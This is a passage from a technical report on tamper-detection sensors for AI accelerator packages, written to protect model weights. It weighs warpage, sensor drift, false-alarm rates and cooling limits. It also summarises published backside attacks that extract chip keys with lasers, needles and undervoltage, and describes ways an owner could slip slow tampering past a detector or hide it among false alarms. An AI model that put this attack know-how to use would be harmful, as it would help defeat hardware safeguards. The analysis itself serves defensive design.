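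The most promising place for a physical unclonable function (PUF) may be the gaps between the dies. A manufacturer could mix particles into the mould compound there and use electrodes on the interposer to measure how their random positions affect capacitance. The compound already contains silica particles, but silica and epoxy store similar amounts of charge, so the manufacturer would probably have to add something like titanium dioxide. Nobody appears to have built such a PUF. It would protect the wiring between the compute dies and the HBM, which very probably carries unencrypted model weights, but an attacker could still reach the dies through their backs.

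## Package size, warpage and false alarms

A tamper sensor measures resistance, capacitance or timing, and a circuit raises the alarm when the reading passes a threshold. Heat, bending and age change the same readings, so a reading past the threshold does not prove an attack. With a tight threshold, an accelerator may erase its keys because a coolant pump failed, but with a loose one, an attacker can make changes too small to trigger the alarm. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this conflict a dilemma, and it gets harder to resolve as packages grow.

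### Packages are getting larger

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that assembles NVIDIA's accelerators, measures its interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 850 square millimetres. The table combines the figures for NVIDIA's products with the roadmap from TSMC (2026) and details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

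| Package | Interposer, in reticles | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 3.3 | 8 |
| Rubin | about 4 | 8 |
| Largest in production, 2026 | 5.5 | up to 12 |
| Planned for 2027 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Planned for 2028 | 14 | 20 |
| Planned for 2029 | more than 14 | 24 |

The 2027 package should need a substrate of 120 by 150 millimetres, more than three times the area of AMD's MI300X. At the 100-micrometre spacing used in the earlier worked example, a mesh over one face would contain 180 metres of copper line.

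TSMC can build large packages reliably. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports yields consistently above 98% at the 5.5-reticle size. Larger packages seem harder to make. NVIDIA has shown a Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, which would have needed 7.5 to 8 reticles, but now plans to use two, according to an unofficial report in TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). Wccftech attributes the change to yield and warpage. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, describe severe warpage in an experimental Intel package 240 millimetres square that they saw at a conference.

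A tamper mesh could make warpage worse. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Limits Come Into Focus* lists thicker layers and more copper among the causes, and a mesh adds thickness and copper.

### Bending and cracking

Packages bend because silicon expands much less than the organic substrate below it. Silicon grows by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming, and a typical substrate by about 15. Over 50 millimetres, measured from the centre of the package to its edge, a change of 80 degrees produces a difference of

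0.05 m × (15 − 2.6) × 10⁻⁶ × 80 ≈ 50 micrometres.

That is as wide as the mesh lines in the earlier example. A square 14-reticle interposer would reach about 55 millimetres from its centre, so the figure applies to the packages planned for 2028. Today's interposers reach a little over 30 millimetres, for a difference of about 32 micrometres.

Solder and underfill stop the silicon and substrate from sliding past each other, so the package bends instead. *Floorplet* (2023), a method for arranging chiplets, includes a formula for the height of the bend. In a large package its main term is

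w(x) ≈ t × Δα × ΔT × x² ÷ (4 × λ × D),

where x is the distance from the centre, Δα is the difference in expansion and ΔT is the change in temperature. The other symbols describe the thickness and stiffness of the layers. Because x is squared, a package twice as wide bends about four times as far at its edges if nothing else changes.

Manufacturers do change other things, such as the stiffness of the lid, so real packages often warp less. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, reports a warpage of only 65 micrometres at room temperature and about 150 micrometres at 240°C for a 91-millimetre TSMC sample with a lid. These were mechanical samples with extra wiring layers to absorb stress, and only one or two went through each of the longer reliability tests.

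In *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, Yip, Tsai and colleagues tested 85-millimetre packages from MediaTek, each with two interposers. One version bowed by 198 micrometres at 25°C and by 153 micrometres in the opposite direction at 250°C. If the bow changed linearly with temperature between those points, an 80°C change would shift it by about 125 micrometres.

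A second version had blank silicon in place of half its memory stacks, and its underfill cracked at the corners of the interposer within 200 heating and cooling cycles. After MediaTek thinned the interposer and made the solder bumps taller, this version survived 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125°C. Careful design can prevent such cracks, but a small crack might set off a sensor in the underfill even though the accelerator still worked normally.

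Bending also stretches the mesh. The mismatch in the example amounts to a strain of 0.1%, which would make a copper line longer and thinner and raise its resistance by about 0.2%. That is 20 times the effect of the one-centimetre bridge in the earlier example. A real mesh would undergo only part of this strain, and comparing two neighbouring lines would cancel most of the remaining change in resistance. Repeated stretching can still crack a copper line, and a detector that checks for cuts cannot distinguish such a crack from drill damage.

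### Slow changes in materials and sensors

The polymers in a package keep changing after it leaves the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliability Risks Shift To The Materials Stack* describes adhesives that shrink as they finish curing, polymers that creep near their softening temperature, and materials that swell as they absorb moisture. Stress left over from assembly often appears later as slow drift rather than sudden failure. Moisture especially affects capacitive sensors, because water stores about 20 times as much charge as epoxy in the same electric field.

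Thermal cycling can also change a structure's shape permanently. *Extended thermal cycling of ATLAS ITk strip modules* (2025) reports on silicon particle detectors glued to other materials. In most of the ordinary modules, the bow reached about 200 micrometres after repeated cycles between −35 and 40°C. The detectors are only a rough analogy for a chip package, but the result suggests that a sensor's reference reading may not stay valid even at the temperature where it was taken.

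The best measurements of how the sensors themselves age come from Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*. They kept an FPGA at 85°C and 20% above its normal voltage for 535 hours, regularly cooling it to 25°C to take readings. They tested two kinds of sensor built from ordinary logic. A ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose frequency shows how fast they switch, slowed by 2.6%. The other sensor was a delay line, which counts how many stages a signal passes in a fixed time. Its count fell 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4. More than three-quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours.

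A 2.6% slowdown in the gates would lower the delay line's reading by only one or two stages, so most of its drift probably came from elsewhere in the measurement, such as the relative timing of its two clocks. ChipletQuake, which checks a package through its power network, also relies on delay sensors, so it would need similar aging tests before anyone could trust its reference recordings for years.

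The FPGA's built-in temperature sensor did worse. Its reading rose by 6 degrees in 14 hours, and from 36 hours onwards it returned a code that corresponds to −273.15°C. The researchers observed no alarm. They tested one device under harsh conditions, so the figures can't be used to predict how an accelerator would age, but the test shows that a sensor can fail unnoticed unless another circuit checks that its readings make sense.

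Manufacturers will also have little long-term data on how these packages age. TSMC has cut the development time for a generation of them from about two years to one, according to TrendForce, and buyers increasingly mix suppliers whose materials behave differently. Several newer designs will be on sale before anyone knows how one design's underfill ages over five years.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

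Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the manufacturer will accept one false alarm per 10,000 package-years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the chance of a false alarm on each reading can be at most

1 ÷ (1,000 × 3.16 × 10⁷ × 10,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and the readings are independent, the threshold must be 7.8 standard deviations above the average. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms would lower it only to 7.2. In these ideal conditions, making false alarms very rare reduces sensitivity only slightly.

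Drift changes this completely. If the average reading moves towards the threshold and the threshold stays where it is, false alarms become much more common:

| Drift, in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms in one package |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 years |
| 1 | 6 years |
| 2 | 3.5 days |
| 3.1 | 12 minutes |

The last row comes from the earlier two-trace mesh, where a one-centimetre bridge shifted the voltage by 50 microvolts and uneven heating could shift it by 20 microvolts. If the designer sets the threshold at 50 microvolts and the noise is low enough that this equals 7.8 standard deviations, uneven heating alone can reduce that margin by 3.1 standard deviations.

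Real readings are not independent either. A package's temperature changes over seconds, so a thousand consecutive readings can all share the same error, and requiring several high readings in a row may not reduce false alarms. Packages in one building also share coolant and power, so a failed pump could push hundreds of them past their thresholds together, even if the average false-alarm rate over the year looked acceptable.

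Rare events such as a voltage surge or a hard knock may also be far more common than a bell curve predicts. The manufacturer could not establish the false-alarm rate by testing, because it would have to run 10,000 packages for three years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one per 10,000 package-years.

Published experiments fall far short of this. In their ten-day test of radio sensing, Staat and colleagues set the threshold so that none of the server's normal readings caused an alarm. The system detected a needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with laboratory equipment, and at 90 to 108 with cheap radios. This is a good result for a running server, but ten days is less than 1/300,000 of 10,000 years.

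Makers of existing security modules reduce false alarms by controlling the modules' surroundings. IBM's 4765 coprocessor is rated only for 10 to 35°C. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* explains that battery-powered sensors are already active during delivery and more prone to false alarms then, so suppliers typically ship the modules in insulated boxes with gel packs. An accelerator package must survive soldering at around 250°C before it reaches a server. The manufacturer would probably have to record the sensors' reference readings, or at least their final values, after soldering, so the alarm would be off for part of the supply chain.

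### A fleet of 100,000 packages

O'Gara and colleagues note that a frontier developer may train a model on more than 100,000 accelerators. For a fleet of 100,000, two possible false alarm rates have very different consequences:

| | 1% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average time between them | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| Packages lost in five years, if each alarm destroys one | about 5% | about 0.05% |
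| Share of alarms that are real, if the owner opens 100 packages in a year | 9% | 91% |

Ordinary hardware faults are more frequent than false alarms would be at either rate. In Meta's Llama 3 run, hardware faults, including those in other parts of the servers and network, caused interruptions at a rate of at most about 15% per accelerator per year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 42 hardware interruptions a day, and a 1% false alarm rate would add fewer than three. If an alarm only interrupted work, a developer could probably tolerate 1%.

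The comparison looks worse if an alarm permanently disables the package, because technicians can fix many ordinary faults with a restart or a new cable. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among the design goals for flexHEG. They roughly guess that a burden starts to matter when it adds 1 or 2% to costs, or 5% if regulation requires it. Losing 5% of the accelerators over five years would use up the larger allowance, even without the cost of the sensors.

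False alarms also weaken inspectors' evidence. At 1% a year, an owner who secretly opened 100 packages could hide the resulting alarms among 1,000 false ones, and an inspector who investigated every alarm would find no tampering in ten cases out of eleven. At 0.01%, almost any alarm would justify a visit. The lower rate is therefore better even when the only response to an alarm is a report.

### Four ways to reduce false alarms

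**Temperature compensation** subtracts the change expected from the measured temperature. It corrects for the largest source of error but needs careful calibration. When Cetin and colleagues placed 79 delay sensors across an FPGA and varied the temperature from 0 to 80°C, some sped up and others slowed down, so no single correction would work for all of them. Detecting a one-centimetre bridge in a single-line mesh would require a temperature reading accurate to about 0.03 degrees. Because the owner controls the cooling, they may also be able to heat the package unevenly and cancel part of the signal from slow tampering if the thermometer is some distance from the mesh.

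Staat and colleagues avoided some of this calibration by discarding the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most across 300 readings, taken before the test while the server's workload varied. This made tampering easier to distinguish overall, but the test would miss a change that appears only at the discarded frequencies.

**Voting** requires several sensors to agree. If at least two of three sensors must exceed the threshold together and their errors are independent, the threshold in the example can fall from 7.8 to 5.4 standard deviations. That makes the system more sensitive to damage over a wide area. But a small hole beside one sensor may not affect the other two, so an attacker could gradually open one without raising an alarm. Voting also doesn't help against causes of error that affect all the sensors, such as a hot package.

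Petrie and Aarne suggest the opposite arrangement, in which any one of many sensors can trigger the response, so an attacker can't disable the system at a single point. With 100 sensors, each would need a threshold of about 8.4 standard deviations to meet the false alarm target, which is a modest increase if drift is under control.

**Slow re-baselining** lets the reference follow the readings as the package ages. If the reference catches up over about 30 days and the threshold is 50 microvolts, a steady change of less than 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.7 microvolts a day will never cause an alarm. Over a year, such a change can add up to about 600 microvolts, as much as twelve one-centimetre bridges would produce, so unlimited re-baselining would be a serious weakness.

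Cetin and colleagues recommend limiting how far the reference may move and changing it only under trusted conditions. The limit must still exceed the drift from normal aging, so a sensor that drifts by 44% is almost useless. Most of the drift came early, so manufacturers could age the sensors before recording the first reference, but the delay line still lost another five or six stages after the first 100 hours of the experiment.

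A **staged response** matches the action to the strength of the evidence. After a small deviation, the accelerator might repeat the measurement, then report the problem or stop accepting new work. After a large one, it would erase the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that somebody investigates any that stop sending it. A staged response limits the harm from most false alarms, but it gives an attacker more time and perhaps a warning that the readings are close to the limit.

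The four remedies matter less for a complete cut in a mesh, because warming and slow aging do not produce anything like a cut unless the copper cracks. A sensible policy would therefore use two thresholds, with immediate erasure for a cut and a slower, staged response for small changes in resistance or capacitance. This policy would work only if the mesh were fine enough that an attacker could not reach anything useful without cutting a line. A laboratory might object that the second threshold falls short of the immediate erasure that FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 4, unless the manufacturer could show that small deviations are not yet detections.

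## Lidless packages and liquid cooling

The tamper boundary most needs a sensor above the accelerator's dies, but whether one can go there depends on how much additional temperature rise the cooling system can tolerate.

### The temperature budget

The temperature of a chip follows a simple equation:

die temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance.

Thermal resistance is the number of degrees of warming for each watt that flows from the transistors to the coolant. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 45°C as the highest coolant temperature for its newest servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* (2026), Rubin's dies can reach 95°C or more. If 95°C is the limit, the cooling system has 50 degrees to work with, and at 2,300 watts its total thermal resistance can be at most

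50 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 0.022 degrees per watt.

That has to cover the silicon, the lid, the base of the cold plate and the thermal interface material, which is a soft or liquid layer that fills the tiny gaps between two surfaces. Colder water would help, but chilling it takes energy.

Heat wastes power even below the temperature limit, because the current that leaks through idle transistors roughly doubles with every 10 degrees of warming. Frore Systems, which sells cold plates, estimates that cooling Rubin by 10 degrees would let it generate about 15% more text. That figure is modeled, not measured, and Frore has a commercial interest in it. If it is roughly right and warming has the opposite effect, a sensor that adds one degree would reduce output by 1 or 2%. Petrie and Aarne guess that a burden starts to matter at about that level.

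### Lids, stiffener rings and bare dies

Leaving out the lid can keep the chip a few degrees cooler. AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* (2025), which covers one of the company's programmable chips, describes a stiffener ring used in place of the lid. The ring is a frame around the edge of the substrate that keeps the package flat and guides the cooler into position.

| Accelerator | Power per package | Top of the package |
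|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | up to 700 W | Bare dies in a frame |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 1,000 to 1,400 W | Lid |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 or 2,300 W | Lid and stiffener |
| AMD MI300X | 750 W | Bare dies in a frame |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | Apparently the same as the MI300X |

The frames in the table are visible in product photographs, though a display sample can differ from what a company ships.

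The lids on NVIDIA's hottest packages also limit bending. NVIDIA may have changed Rubin's lid since Chu and colleagues described it. In *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues*, Mujtaba relays rumours that the two-piece lid bent too much in volume production and that NVIDIA replaced it with a single piece.

Ahmad and colleagues report TSMC's tests of a package with four large heater dies and eight memory stacks, cooled with 40°C water at one to two litres a minute. The package could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts with a lid and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without one, about 30% more.

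The difference is large enough that some owners want to remove the lid themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies are considering Rubin GPUs without lids for production use, despite a greater risk of mechanical damage. If companies routinely remove lids to improve cooling, a missing lid would be weak evidence of tampering. A regulator who relied on the lid would have to forbid its removal, and owners would lose the extra performance.

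NVIDIA has also reportedly explored a design with no lid or package substrate. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explores CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Platform) PCB packaging with next-gen Rubin GR150 GPUs* describes mounting the interposer directly onto the circuit board. This design would remove two places where an engineer could put a mesh, and the board would have to become part of the tamper boundary.

### What a sensor in the heat path can be made of

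The thermal resistance of a flat layer is

R = t ÷ (k × A),

where t is its thickness, k is the thermal conductivity of its material and A is its area. Suppose 1,200 watts flow evenly through 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, about the area of two large compute dies. For a plastic film 50 micrometres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree,

R = 0.00005 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.16 degrees per watt.

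The film alone has seven times the resistance that Rubin's whole cooling system can have. At 1,200 watts it adds about 190 degrees, which would destroy the chip. The same calculation gives very different results for other materials:

| Layer | Conductivity (W/mK) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 µm plastic film | 0.2 | 190 degrees |
| 50 µm thermal grease | 5 | 7.5 degrees |
| 50 µm alumina, a common ceramic | 25 | 1.5 degrees |
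| 100 µm silicon | 120 | 0.6 degrees |
| 1 µm silicon dioxide | 1.4 | 0.5 degrees |
| 50 µm aluminium nitride, a costlier ceramic | 170 | 0.2 degrees |
| 10 µm copper | 400 | 0.02 degrees |

A sensor above the dies therefore has to be made of metal, silicon or a thin ceramic. In a copper mesh, the insulation around the copper causes almost all of the temperature rise. Silicon dioxide works as the insulator because chipmakers can deposit it in very thin layers. A copper mesh with a micrometre of oxide on each side would add about one degree at 1,200 watts and two at 2,300. The mesh that Miki and colleagues built into the back of a chip is close to this design. CEA-Leti's shield has a metal line between two layers of polymer, which would together add nearly 40 degrees even if each were only 5 micrometres thick.

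Real chips do not heat evenly. Tom's Hardware's *Diamond-infused watercooling coldplates for 2,300W Nvidia Rubin drop temps* gives 770 watts per square centimetre for Rubin's hot spots, ten times the average in this example. Above such a spot, the oxide-insulated mesh could add up to 11 degrees, but the actual increase would be lower because heat also spreads sideways through the silicon. A designer could leave wider gaps in the mesh over the hottest circuits, but those gaps would show an attacker where to drill.

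If NVIDIA made the sensor mesh as a separate silicon plate and attached it with grease, the grease would raise the chip's temperature more than ten times as much as the plate would. The mesh therefore has to be part of the die or the lid, or fused to one of them without glue.

Diamond would avoid much of this trouble because it insulates electrically and conducts heat several times better than copper. In *Advanced Liquid Cooling for 2.5D ICs*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a diamond heat spreader with internal liquid channels for such packages. They designed it for cooling, but a metal line on its surface would need little extra insulation.

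### Under the cold plate or around it

The alternative is to move the sensor out of the heat path. Petrie and Aarne describe placing the enclosure either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

An enclosure **between the chip and the cooler** has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The tubing stays outside it, so a technician can take off a leaking cold plate, clean away the old interface material and apply new material without opening the enclosure. However, the technician would be scraping the top of a sensor, and a deep scratch could cut the mesh and erase the keys. On Rubin, the liquid metal above the lid conducts electricity, so a pinhole in the oxide could cause a short circuit. A thin layer of hard ceramic over the mesh would help, but it would make the chip another fraction of a degree hotter.

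An enclosure around both the package and the cold plate can be made of ordinary plastic and copper, because the heat leaves in the coolant instead of passing through the wall. The coolant still needs a way out, and Petrie and Aarne suggest running the tubes through the enclosure, perhaps with a porous layer that lets liquid pass but blocks tools. A tube that carries a litre or two a minute is usually several millimetres wide, while the sensors described in earlier sections are meant to detect holes of a fraction of a millimetre. This opening is less dangerous than its width suggests, because a tool pushed down the tube would enter the cold plate and still have to cut through its copper base. The porous layer might not be worth adding, because it would also catch dirt.

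Another option is to seal a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary. But the loop would probably need a pump, which nobody could replace without breaking the seal, and the heat exchanger would use up several of the 50 degrees. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and whose exact shape a radio sensor could monitor. Rubin systems have no fans, so the foam would mostly suit older hardware.

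Servicing is the main weakness of the larger enclosure. The interface material is sealed inside, so it has to last as long as the chip, and a new design can't safely be assumed to meet that requirement. Mujtaba relays rumours that the mixture of indium and graphite in Rubin was unstable and that NVIDIA was replacing it with plain graphite. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia Vera Rubin issues reportedly cleared, supply chain eyes 3Q26 ramp* reports that problems tied to a cooling change were largely resolved before mass production. If NVIDIA had found such a problem after sealing the enclosures, it would have had to break every seal or replace the hardware.

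On Rubin, an enclosure around the cooler would also extend beyond the package. Chu and colleagues describe a single cold plate module that covers the whole board, including two GPUs, a CPU, the CPU's memory modules and the voltage regulators. Enclosing all of that would prevent the owner from reaching the power supply just outside the package. But the memory modules sit in sockets so that technicians can replace them, and replacing one would set off the alarm. The factory already attaches the cold plate right after it assembles the board, so it could add the seal at the same step.

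### Coolant in the lid or the silicon

These options assume that a technician can remove the cold plate, which may not be true for much longer. Rubin's cold plate has finer channels than its predecessor's, 100 micrometres apart instead of 150. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* describes the next step as a microchannel lid, which combines the lid and cold plate in one part so that coolant flows through the lid itself and heat crosses one less joint. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Might Switch Up Cooling Solutions With Next-Gen Rubin Ultra* relayed an unconfirmed report that NVIDIA was discussing microchannel cooling for Rubin Ultra with suppliers. At the end of October 2026, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) was still comparing 0.1-millimetre microchannels with vapour chambers, flat sealed containers in which a liquid evaporates at the hot side and condenses at the cool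 side.

TSMC has gone further and brought the coolant to the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Exploring On-Chip, Semiconductor-Integrated Watercooling* describes early tests of three designs. One had channels cut into the chip. The other two had channels in a second piece of silicon, joined to the chip by fused oxide in one design and liquid metal in the other. The channels in the chip worked best and removed up to 2.6 kilowatts of heat.

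By 2025 TSMC had built a silicon cooler fused to the backs of the dies in a large package. Nenni (2025), in *Breaking the Thermal Wall*, reports that its thermal resistance is about 14% lower than that of a liquid-cooled package with a lid, and expected TSMC to lead the move to commercial use by 2027. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that it could dissipate more than 3 kilowatts with 40°C water.

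In 2026 TSMC showed a version with tiny silicon pillars on the back of each die and water flowing between them. Ahmad and colleagues report removing 4 kilowatts of heat at four litres a minute and 5.3 kilowatts at eight. Cooling in packages with ordinary cold plates stopped improving beyond four litres a minute because the interface material limited heat transfer. TSMC had to develop new sealants to hold the water in while the package bends and expands, and its test package showed no leaks.

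In 2025, Microsoft reported that channels etched into a chip could remove heat up to three times as well as a cold plate (Bolgar, *AI chips are getting hotter*). InfoQ (2025) described the work as still experimental. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues reported results from a working NVIDIA GPU, the GH200, into which Microsoft had etched channels. Thermal resistance was 51 to 60% lower for the GPU and 27 to 37% lower for its memory, which still had a conventional cold plate. The researchers found no measurable erosion of the silicon after six months.

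钛媒体's *芯片冷却，涌现大量“黑科技”* (2026), a Chinese survey of new cooling methods, describes two Korean projects relevant to other parts of the package. Researchers at KAIST, a technical university, cut branching channels into silicon and used room-temperature water to keep it below 100°C at 2,000 watts per square centimetre, far above the heat flux at Rubin's hot spots. SK hynix, a memory maker, plans to put a heat-conducting silicon block between each HBM stack and the GPU. Capacitive electrodes might otherwise occupy that space to monitor the wiring to the memory, so a sensor would have to share the space or become part of the block.

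| Cooling | Between the die and the coolant | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a lid | Two joints, the lid and the plate | On sale |
| Cold plate on bare dies | One joint and the plate | On sale |
| Microchannel lid | One joint and the lid's base | Reported for future products |
| Silicon cooler fused to the dies | Oxide and silicon | TSMC test packages |
| Pillars or channels in the dies | Only the die's own silicon | TSMC test package, Microsoft's modified GPU |

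*A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) attributes the slow adoption of microchannel cooling to packaging, reliability, maintenance and cost. Because adoption is slow, a manufacturer that wants to add tamper sensors to these coolers still has time to influence their design.

### A bonded cooler as a tamper lid

A cooler fused to the dies has several properties that a tamper lid needs. It is permanent, so nobody has an innocent reason to remove it. Prying it off would probably break the dies, which is roughly what FIPS 140-3 requires of a strong enclosure at Level 3. It is also made of silicon, so the factory could build a fine copper mesh into it, which would raise temperatures by a degree or two.

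The best place for the mesh would be the bottom of the cooler, underneath the channels. The coolant would then flow entirely above the mesh, so the mesh would need no holes for the inlet or outlet. Someone drilling or grinding from above would go through the channels and then the mesh before reaching the die. This placement favours TSMC's fused cooler over the designs with pillars or channels in the die, even though those cool better. When coolant touches the die, a mesh above the coolant needs openings for the water, and a mesh below it has to fit into the thin silicon left under the channels.

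The mesh would also need electrical connections to a detector. Miki and colleagues ran their mesh's connections through the die's silicon. A plain oxide joint carries no signals, so the manufacturer would have to add copper contacts to it.

Coolant pressure would be an unreliable second sensor. A hole would cause a leak, but the owner controls the coolant and can drain it before drilling. A vapour chamber would be better in this respect because its liquid is sealed inside at low pressure. Drilling into it, even with the power off, would let air in and ruin its ability to spread heat. But the attacker could fit a different cooler afterwards, so the damage would be useful mainly as evidence for an inspector.

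A bonded cooler would still leave much of the package exposed. TSMC's pillars and Microsoft's channels are only on the compute dies, so the HBM stacks, the gaps between dies and the underside would need other protection. Nobody appears to have built a bonded cooler with a tamper sensor.

Faults in the cooling could also look like attacks. Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations over six months. Six months has about that many hours, so Microsoft may have taken hourly readings from a single machine. If so, a sensor that erased the keys at any cooling anomaly would have erased them about every three weeks, although the possible blockages became rarer over time. Unusual temperatures should therefore trigger only the milder steps of a staged response.

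Repairs would become much more expensive. A technician can replace a leaking cold plate and keep the GPU, but a leak or permanent blockage in a bonded cooler would mean discarding the compute dies and all the memory in the package. If 1% of coolers failed each year, an owner would lose about 5% of the packages in five years, as many as with a false alarm rate of 1% a year. Some discarded packages would still have working dies with the keys in their fuses. An owner who wanted samples to practise tampering on could report cooling failures and keep the hardware, so the manufacturer or the regulator would have to collect and count every failed package.

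## Access to compute dies through the back of the silicon

An owner who keeps a failed package may still have working dies with keys in them, and the shortest way into those dies is through the back. Engineers who analyse chip failures inspect chips from the back because many layers of metal block the view from the front. Near-infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres passes through silicon. In a flip-chip package the back of the die faces up, so once someone removes the cooler and any lid, only silicon separates the transistors from a microscope.

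Light can cross a tamper boundary without cutting anything, so a mesh that detects drilling may not react to a laser shining between its wires.

### Reading, imaging and disturbing a chip

To observe a signal, an analyst focuses a laser through the silicon onto a transistor and measures the reflected light, which changes slightly with the transistor's voltage. *No Place to Hide* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues) puts the change at around 100 parts per million, so the chip usually has to repeat the same operation many times while the analyst averages the readings. A circuit that mixes fresh random numbers into every operation is therefore hard to observe this way.

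Other techniques can read a stored bit while it is not changing, so the attacker does not need to make the chip repeat an operation. In thermal laser stimulation, a laser warms the transistors of a memory cell, and the effect on the supply current shows whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency, and only transistors that are switched on show the ripple clearly in the light they reflect.

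An attacker can also induce errors with light of a shorter wavelength, which frees electric charge in the silicon and can flip a bit. The attacker may be able to work out an encryption circuit's key by comparing its correct and faulty results.

| Aim | Access and preparation | Equipment | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe signals with light | Bare silicon, sometimes thinned | Laser scanning microscope | Running and repeating one operation |
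| Image stored bits with light | Bare silicon, sometimes thinned | The same microscope and a connection to the supply | Paused, or off except for the key memory |
| Induce errors | Bare silicon | Laser, coil or needle | Running |
| Observe or image with electrons | Nearly all the silicon above the target removed | Electron microscope with a vacuum chamber | Powered inside the vacuum |

Failure analysis laboratories and some universities rent out such microscopes, so an attacker does not need to own one.

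Some attacks need no microscope. Nagata and Miki describe touching the back of a chip with a needle to pick up voltage changes of around 20 millivolts that spread through the silicon from working circuits. About 10,000 recordings were enough to find the key of an encryption circuit without countermeasures. On a test chip from a 180-nanometre process, high-voltage pulses through a needle caused errors confined to one byte at a time, and the researchers recovered all 16 bytes of the key. A magnetic coil disturbed a wider area and was less precise.

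### Attacks on programmable chips, 2016 to 2026

Most published attacks through the back have targeted FPGAs, which researchers can buy easily and load with their own circuits.

| Year | Target | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FPGA with a PUF-based key generator | 60 nm | First laser voltage probing attack on a secure chip |
| 2018 | Xilinx UltraScale FPGA | 20 nm | 256-bit key read by thermal laser stimulation |
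| 2020 | FPGA with protected encryption circuits | 60 nm | Full keys recovered by laser logic state imaging |
| 2025 | AMD FPGAs | 28 nm | Stored secrets imaged after sensors failed to respond |
| 2026 | AMD 7-Series FPGAs | 28 nm | Decrypted configuration data recovered, in two separate reports |

In the 2016 attack, Lohrke and colleagues got around the PUF by aiming the laser at the registers that hold the key while the chip uses it.

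The 2018 experiment matters more for an accelerator that an owner can unplug. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a key from an FPGA's battery-powered memory while the rest of the board was off. They made one measurement through the back, without modifying the package, and estimated that developing the attack took less than seven hours. Because the FPGA was off, it couldn't respond to tampering by erasing the key, the ability that leads chip designers to consider such memory safer than fuses. Both papers by Lohrke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a scanning electron microscope could read fuses, though on older chips than today's accelerators.

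Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, defeated masking, a standard defence that splits each secret bit x into random shares:

x = x₀ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ x_d.

Masking splits a secret value x into random shares, and an attacker who sees only some of them learns nothing about x. This works well against an attacker with one or two probes, but an image of the whole circuit captures every share at once, so the work of reading the shares grows only in proportion to their number. Researchers found the key from one snapshot when they knew the register positions. When they didn't, they used several snapshots and a program that solves logical constraints.

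Keeping a chip's layout secret helps less than it used to. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) combined laser images with automatic image recognition to extract keys without knowledge of the layout.

Alarms may not protect a chip. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) found that clock and voltage sensors could fail to respond to an abnormal supply voltage, leaving secrets in place for imaging. According to CASA's *Researchers uncover new security vulnerability in FPGA chips*, the team also bypassed the alarm handler of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, running on an FPGA. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists newer products, including the 7-nanometre Versal family, as under investigation, but this is not evidence that they are vulnerable.

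AMD's notices *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) and *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) both place attacks through the back of the silicon outside the threat model for the affected FPGAs. The later notice advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or coatings that hinder access to the die. AMD therefore relies on protection outside the silicon for this threat.

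### At 7 nanometres and below

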